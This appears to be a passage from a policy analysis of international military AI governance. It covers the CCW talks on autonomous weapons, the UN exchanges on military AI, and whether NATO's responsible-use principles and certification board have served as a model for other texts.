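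It is harder to say whether new rules are needed at all. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it does not specify how large an area the drone may search, or for how long. Austria warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. That is a good argument for more detail, but non-binding guidelines could also provide it. The argument for binding rules is that governments can't drop them as easily. The stalled Political Declaration shows how quickly a voluntary effort can lose its main sponsor.

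### Where the Allies stood

Belgium was the only Ally in the group of seven, alongside Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. In October, Belgium had warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would damage confidence in the CCW. Norway also wanted negotiations. It told the September meeting that a binding treaty should be one aim, but that the mandate should also leave room for guidelines. Belgium and Norway had submitted the *Working paper* (2025) with Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland. In it, supporters including Bulgaria said they were ready to move towards negotiations.

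France, Britain and Germany were more cautious, to different degrees. In the United Nations transcript, France suggested that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but offered to work on any version that everyone could accept. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the GGE's report and could command broad support. Germany looked forward to discussing the next mandate and to deeper work on "a meaningful instrument". Neither Britain nor Germany asked for negotiations or took a position on legal force, so their statements do not show support for a treaty. Spain asked for the best possible mandate, and Italy for an agreed approach.

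On the GGE's last day, Turkey maintained that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new duties, and pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Allies that accept the same report may therefore interpret the legal duties it describes differently.

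A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the US position had hardened over the previous six months, and Washington had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the draft. The United States was the only Ally to vote against the October resolution. Countries could vote for the resolution and still want a non-binding text, so it is unclear from the 163 votes in favour how many other Allies would accept a treaty.

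### The General Assembly's talks on military AI

The General Assembly is also discussing AI in the military domain, a subject closer to the DARB's because both cover much more than weapons. Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views. A year later, resolution 80/58 set up informal exchanges on the subject. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, sponsored that resolution. The United States and Russia voted against it, so on this track too one Ally opposed another's proposal.

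States held the exchanges in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. The United States, which saw deciding the future of AI at the UN as a violation of national sovereignty, did not attend. Russia attended despite its vote on the resolution, and submitted a working paper. It wanted any dialogue to operate by consensus and involve all the big powers, and it proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue. Just Security calls this possibly "mischievous", because American opposition had already kept the commission from meeting formally in 2026. China had voted for the resolution and supported a new UN process.

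Most participants wanted a permanent process at the UN. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state could join. Some suggested it focus on specific topics, such as how to design responsible systems. A group with that focus would deal with many of the same issues as the DARB, and NATO's members could bring their experience to it. Just Security suggests requiring consensus for any outcome, which might persuade the United States and Russia to take part. But that rule would also give them the same veto that has slowed the LAWS talks.

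The decision was harder because the Assembly's disarmament committee met in October, a month before the CCW parties decided the GGE's future, and many states wanted to know that result before committing to another process. It is unclear what the Assembly decided about military AI in autumn 2026.

### What a NATO certificate could settle

NATO's own link to the LAWS talks is its 2022 implementation plan for autonomous systems, which commits NATO to align with the CCW's 2019 guiding principles. The plan also confirms that all six PRUs apply to AI-enabled autonomous systems and names the DARB as one means of putting them into practice. The Allies could easily agree to align with the guiding principles because every CCW party had already accepted them, including those that now disagree about a treaty.

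The plan describes NATO's work as complementary to guidelines "agreed or to be agreed in the CCW". This wording leaves room for the 2026 elements but does not commit NATO to them. One of the plan's goals is a shared characterisation of autonomous systems among Allies, and the GGE's description of LAWS would give them a starting point for characterising autonomous weapons.

Certification under the PRUs would be a suitable way to check many of the measures in the GGE's report. An assessor could check whether the team behind the armed drone had defined its targets and search area, tested it in snow, looked for bias and made sure an operator could stop it. The assessor could also ask for new tests after a change of model, which would partly make up for one of the September deletions. But nearly all of the alliance's weapons belong to national forces, for which the DARB's tools are optional.

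Governments cannot rely on certification to decide which weapons should exist. Suppose the team adapts the drone to hunt people instead of vehicles. If it defines the new use, tests it thoroughly and keeps perfect records, reviewers applying a process standard would have no reason to refuse a certificate. The ICRC would still want the weapon banned, because it objects to targeting people however well the drone is engineered. Testing would matter more for a ban on unpredictable weapons, since repeated trials can show how much a drone's behaviour varies, but governments would still have to decide how much variation is too much.

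If only some Allies joined a protocol, Belgium, for example, might be legally barred from using a drone that American forces could still deploy in the same operation. Belgian commanders could learn from a shared certificate how the drone had performed in testing, but the certificate would not make it lawful for them to use the drone.

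## Has NATO's approach served as a model?

NATO wants its way of governing military AI to spread beyond its members. In its 2021 strategy it aimed to "lead by example", and in the 2024 revision it promised to use its "convening power to influence international norms and standards". Several later texts on military AI resemble the PRUs. But the United States had very similar principles before NATO did, so the resemblance may only show that both NATO and the later texts drew on the American principles.

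### What would count as influence

The clearest evidence would be an official's statement that a text drew on NATO's, or a document that cites NATO as a source. A government's decision to set up a board like the DARB, or to adopt its certification process, would also be good evidence, provided the government had not got the idea elsewhere. Shared wording is weaker evidence, and points to NATO only if a phrase appeared there first and is unusual enough that two drafters would be unlikely to choose it independently. "Human responsibility" fails this test because nearly everyone who writes about military AI uses the term.

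The Allies agreed the PRUs themselves, so a German or Norwegian paper that cites them shows only that a member remembers its own commitments. A citation from a non-member like Kenya or Brazil, for example in the views that governments sent to the UN under resolution 79/239, would be much stronger evidence that NATO's approach has served as a model.

The principles and the certification standard need separate tests of whether they have served as a model, because any government can copy a public list of principles but not a standard it has never seen.

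### Two clauses, from the Pentagon to REAIM

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which say its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress, describes them as the basis of the Pentagon's later work on responsible AI. NATO's list, which followed 20 months later, kept all five ideas, renamed some ("equitable" became "bias mitigation") and added lawfulness as a separate principle. NATO said it had drawn on "Allied approaches" and on work in international forums, but didn't name any of them.

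The clauses on disengaging or deactivating a system and on reducing unintended bias make it easier to trace how wording passed from one document to another. The Political Declaration appears twice in the table because the United States revised it nine months after the launch.

| Text | Disengaging or deactivating a system | Unintended bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, February 2020 | Ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it |
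| NATO, October 2021 | Ability to take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation", "when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour" | "Proactive steps" to minimise it |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | As in the Pentagon's principles | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating", "when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior" | "Proactive steps" to minimise it |

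The first version of the Declaration repeats the Pentagon's clauses almost word for word. In the U.S. State Department's current text, both clauses are closer to NATO's wording. The first now says "proactive" instead of "deliberate", and the second now gives switching a system off as one example of a response. The last six words of that second clause match NATO's apart from the American spelling.

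Two changes toward NATO's wording, one of them involving a run of six words, are less likely to be chance than a single changed word would be. The United States revised the text to win more endorsers, and many of the most likely candidates were Allies that had already accepted NATO's phrasing, so borrowing it would have made sense. The Declaration doesn't mention NATO, so this remains an inference from the wording, but it is the best sign of NATO's influence in any of these texts.

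If the inference is right, NATO's contribution made the Declaration looser. The Pentagon's wording requires that the operator of the hypothetical armed drone be able to call it off or shut it down. Under the later wording, a developer could argue that another response, such as restricting the drone to surveillance, is enough. There are decent reasons for this flexibility, since switching off an air-defence system during an attack, for example, might endanger more people than the fault itself.

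Elsewhere the Declaration is closer to the Pentagon's principles than to NATO's. It requires tests of "safety, security, and effectiveness", as the Pentagon did in 2020, whereas NATO had replaced "effectiveness" with "robustness". It also keeps the Pentagon's list of what must be auditable, including data sources and documentation, while NATO had shortened that list. Both texts therefore derive mainly from the Pentagon's principles, and NATO was at most a second source for a couple of the Declaration's clauses.

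The REAIM documents are harder to trace because they follow no earlier list as closely. The 2023 Call to Action stresses safeguards and human oversight in general terms. A single clause in the 2024 Blueprint seeks safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences, including those caused by bias in data or algorithms, but does not specify the safeguards. The Blueprint also pairs "explainability and traceability", as NATO's third principle does, but explainability was already a common term in civilian AI ethics. The 2026 Pathways ask states to tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it, an idea found in both the Pentagon and NATO lists. These similarities do not point to NATO in particular.

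*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) compared 13 international initiatives, seven of them military, and sorted their principles into seven areas. Bias or harm mitigation appeared in all but one of the initiatives, so a bias clause is weak evidence of which source a text's drafters used. Sweijs and Romansky found that governability, the area that includes disengagement, was prominent in the Political Declaration and NATO's principles. The disengagement clause is therefore better evidence of a text's source, and it can be traced back to the Pentagon.

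Six of the seven areas also have names close to those of NATO's principles. Sweijs and Romansky chose the names after reading all the documents and checking their categories against the academic literature, so the similarity doesn't show that anyone copied NATO's list. It does suggest that the list covers the subject well. The survey dates from September 2024, so it leaves out the two later REAIM texts.

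### Who gives NATO credit?

Between May and December 2025, the governments behind REAIM held five regional consultations with help from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Participants discussed their national policies, good practices and how REAIM had affected them, so the record is a good place to look for NATO's influence. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that several states said the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed their national policies. Some also said that REAIM had helped with legal reviews of weapons and with certification.

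Afina lists other regional efforts, including a 2025 statement by Southeast Asian defence ministers, an African Union working group and a 2024 conference of defence ministers from the Americas. The account mentions neither NATO nor the DARB. The omission is some evidence that NATO's approach has not served as a model, because Europe and North America had their own session in Geneva. But that session lasted one day, and the account is a summary that does not name most speakers, so it could easily have omitted a passing reference to the PRUs.

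Two of the national practices in Afina's account resemble parts of the DARB's job. One state has set up a unit in its armed forces to make sure military AI complies with humanitarian law, and another has a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. Afina doesn't connect either with NATO.

The Dutch government also launched a global commission of experts, GC REAIM, at the first REAIM summit. The commission's main report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), makes recommendations for each stage of a system's life. In the foreword, the chair, Byung-se Yun, presents the recommendations as a complement to UN resolutions and a way to put the REAIM declarations into practice. Someone from the NATO Innovation Fund, a NATO-backed investor, commented on the work, as did the Red Cross and the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore. The fund's involvement does not mean that the report credits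 the DARB. Yun also calls for global governance and "not dominance by any single nation or bloc". A commission with that aim has a reason not to present a military alliance's rules as its model, even if its members found them useful.

### A method that outsiders cannot copy

The case for NATO as a model is weaker for certification. The DARB has not published its standard, so a foreign defence ministry could not adopt it. A ministry looking for a template would do better to start with the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, which is public and on which NATO's version is based.

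The known influence between the Pentagon and NATO also ran from America to Europe, since the Pentagon helped develop NATO's version of the toolkit. NATO may have changed much of it, and the certification standard may not draw on the toolkit at all. But judging by the public evidence, NATO adapted an American method and did not invent one that others adopted.

The Pathways encourage certification where appropriate, but this idea need not have come from the DARB. Armed forces were certifying aircraft and munitions long before they used AI, and NATO's own reliability principle refers to "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", so certification was already familiar when the board began work.

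There seems to be demand for such a method. Many governments at the UNIDIR consultations expected to buy military AI from abroad, and participants wanted purchasing guidelines and baseline expectations for suppliers. Afina also describes an exercise that shows what buyers would want from suppliers. Participants played officials in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems. They voted for three of ten safeguards for each system, and UNIDIR then converted the votes into shares for each region.

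One of the systems was decision-support software for commanders. Participants from Europe and North America gave 16% of their votes to regular audits by an independent third party, while those from Africa gave 2% and those from Asia and the Pacific 1%. The pattern reversed for access to the supplier's own records, such as training data and test protocols, which got 17% of the votes from African participants, 15% from those in Asia and the Pacific, and 3% from those in Europe and North America. The votes show participants' own priorities, not national positions. A low share doesn't mean that participants thought audits worthless, since some valued outside reviews but worried about confidentiality.

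Even so, the result suggests that a NATO certificate alone would not impress many foreign buyers. An African ministry that wanted the hypothetical image-analysis tool would learn more from its test results, such as those on desert images, than from a statement that the developer followed a good process. A process standard can require developers to record those results. For the standard to become a model abroad, NATO would have to publish it, and suppliers would have to let buyers see the records.

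NATO's approach also leaves a hard problem unsolved among its own members. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making Allied systems work together but has not settled who may authorise them to kill. Suppose two Allies use the same autonomous system, but one sets stricter conditions for a lethal strike. If the system proposes a strike faster than anyone can properly review it, it is unclear whose rule applies and who answers for the result. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the Allies field a shared system. Another group of states that adopted the PRUs would still have to settle these questions itself.

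### A closed club and a change in Washington

NATO planned to spread its norms by working with partner countries, international organisations, Allied industry and universities. Its limited membership makes this difficult. The 30 states that belonged to NATO in 2021 wrote the PRUs, and nobody else had a vote. At the UNIDIR consultations, some participants saw even REAIM as Western-led and worried about double standards, and many states preferred to hold such discussions at the UN. REAIM drew that complaint even though South Korea and Kenya were among its hosts, so a NATO text would presumably meet more suspicion.

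NATO's ideas may therefore spread more easily when they aren't attributed to NATO, for instance when Dutch or Spanish officials help to draft a REAIM document. Such borrowing would leave few citations, so the lack of credit is weaker evidence against NATO's influence than it first appears, although it isn't evidence for that influence either.

Washington's shift towards faster adoption of military AI may be the larger obstacle, because the alliance's unity on the subject had depended on American leadership. ICDS attributes the shift to competition with China. It cites a presidential memorandum that calls for the military to adopt the most advanced AI models faster, and a new Pentagon strategy with similar goals.

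That strategy dates from January 2026 and calls for an "AI first" fighting force. GAO explains that it also changes what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. Under the strategy, the armed forces should use models free of usage policies (suppliers' rules about what customers may do with a product) that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon therefore treats removing some restrictions as part of being responsible. NATO's principles don't forbid this, since they require lawful use and don't mention suppliers' terms. But removing restrictions is a very different emphasis from testing, traceability and the ability to switch a system off.

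The Pentagon's digital and AI office, which puts the 2020 principles into practice, has also lost some standing. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defence, but since August 2025 it has been under the official in charge of research and engineering. GAO recommended that the office define roles and a meeting schedule for the forum where officials settle questions about responsible AI, and deal with a shortage of suitable staff.

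GAO still describes responsible AI as the Pentagon's way of carrying out its ethical principles. The Pentagon seems to have kept the principles but to be paying less attention to the caution behind them. That may hurt NATO's influence abroad about as much as abandoning them would, because it is hard for NATO to serve as a model when its largest member, which also supplied most of the original wording, is setting a different example.

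### Could European Allies carry the principles forward?

The PRUs remain NATO policy, and European governments can apply them at home and promote them abroad even without strong US support. Most European Allies endorsed the Pathways without the United States, and Belgium and Norway have pushed for stronger rules at the UN. According to ICDS, Europeans are more concerned than Americans about whether AI is safe, transparent and accountable, and less inclined to treat speed as a goal in itself.

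Much depends on how Europe organises its defence as American support shrinks. In *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, Fix and Fiott (2026) describe three possibilities: a NATO in which Europeans take the main responsibility for conventional defence, a defence union within the EU, and a looser coalition of willing states that includes Ukraine. They expect some combination. In a more European NATO, the PRUs and the DARB could stay in place. An EU union or a coalition would have to adopt the principles for itself. If it cited NATO when it did so, that would be evidence, now missing, that NATO's approach had served as a model, although most of the states involved would be Allies anyway. Ukraine's agreement would be stronger evidence because it is outside the alliance and uses AI in combat.

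There are two reasons for doubt. The first is that European forces rely on American technology, including the most advanced models, and ICDS finds their own adoption of AI uneven. A small army that urgently needs an American system has little power to insist on extra tests. The second is that European governments want speed. Britain's new government has recently raised its ambitions for military AI, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argue in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that these ambitions need limits.

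European Allies would have more leverage if they bought together. Several of them could write the same requirements into their contracts, such as a defined use, tests under local conditions and a right to see the results. American suppliers would have to comply to win the sale. Governments outside NATO could copy the contract terms, even if the DARB never published its standard.
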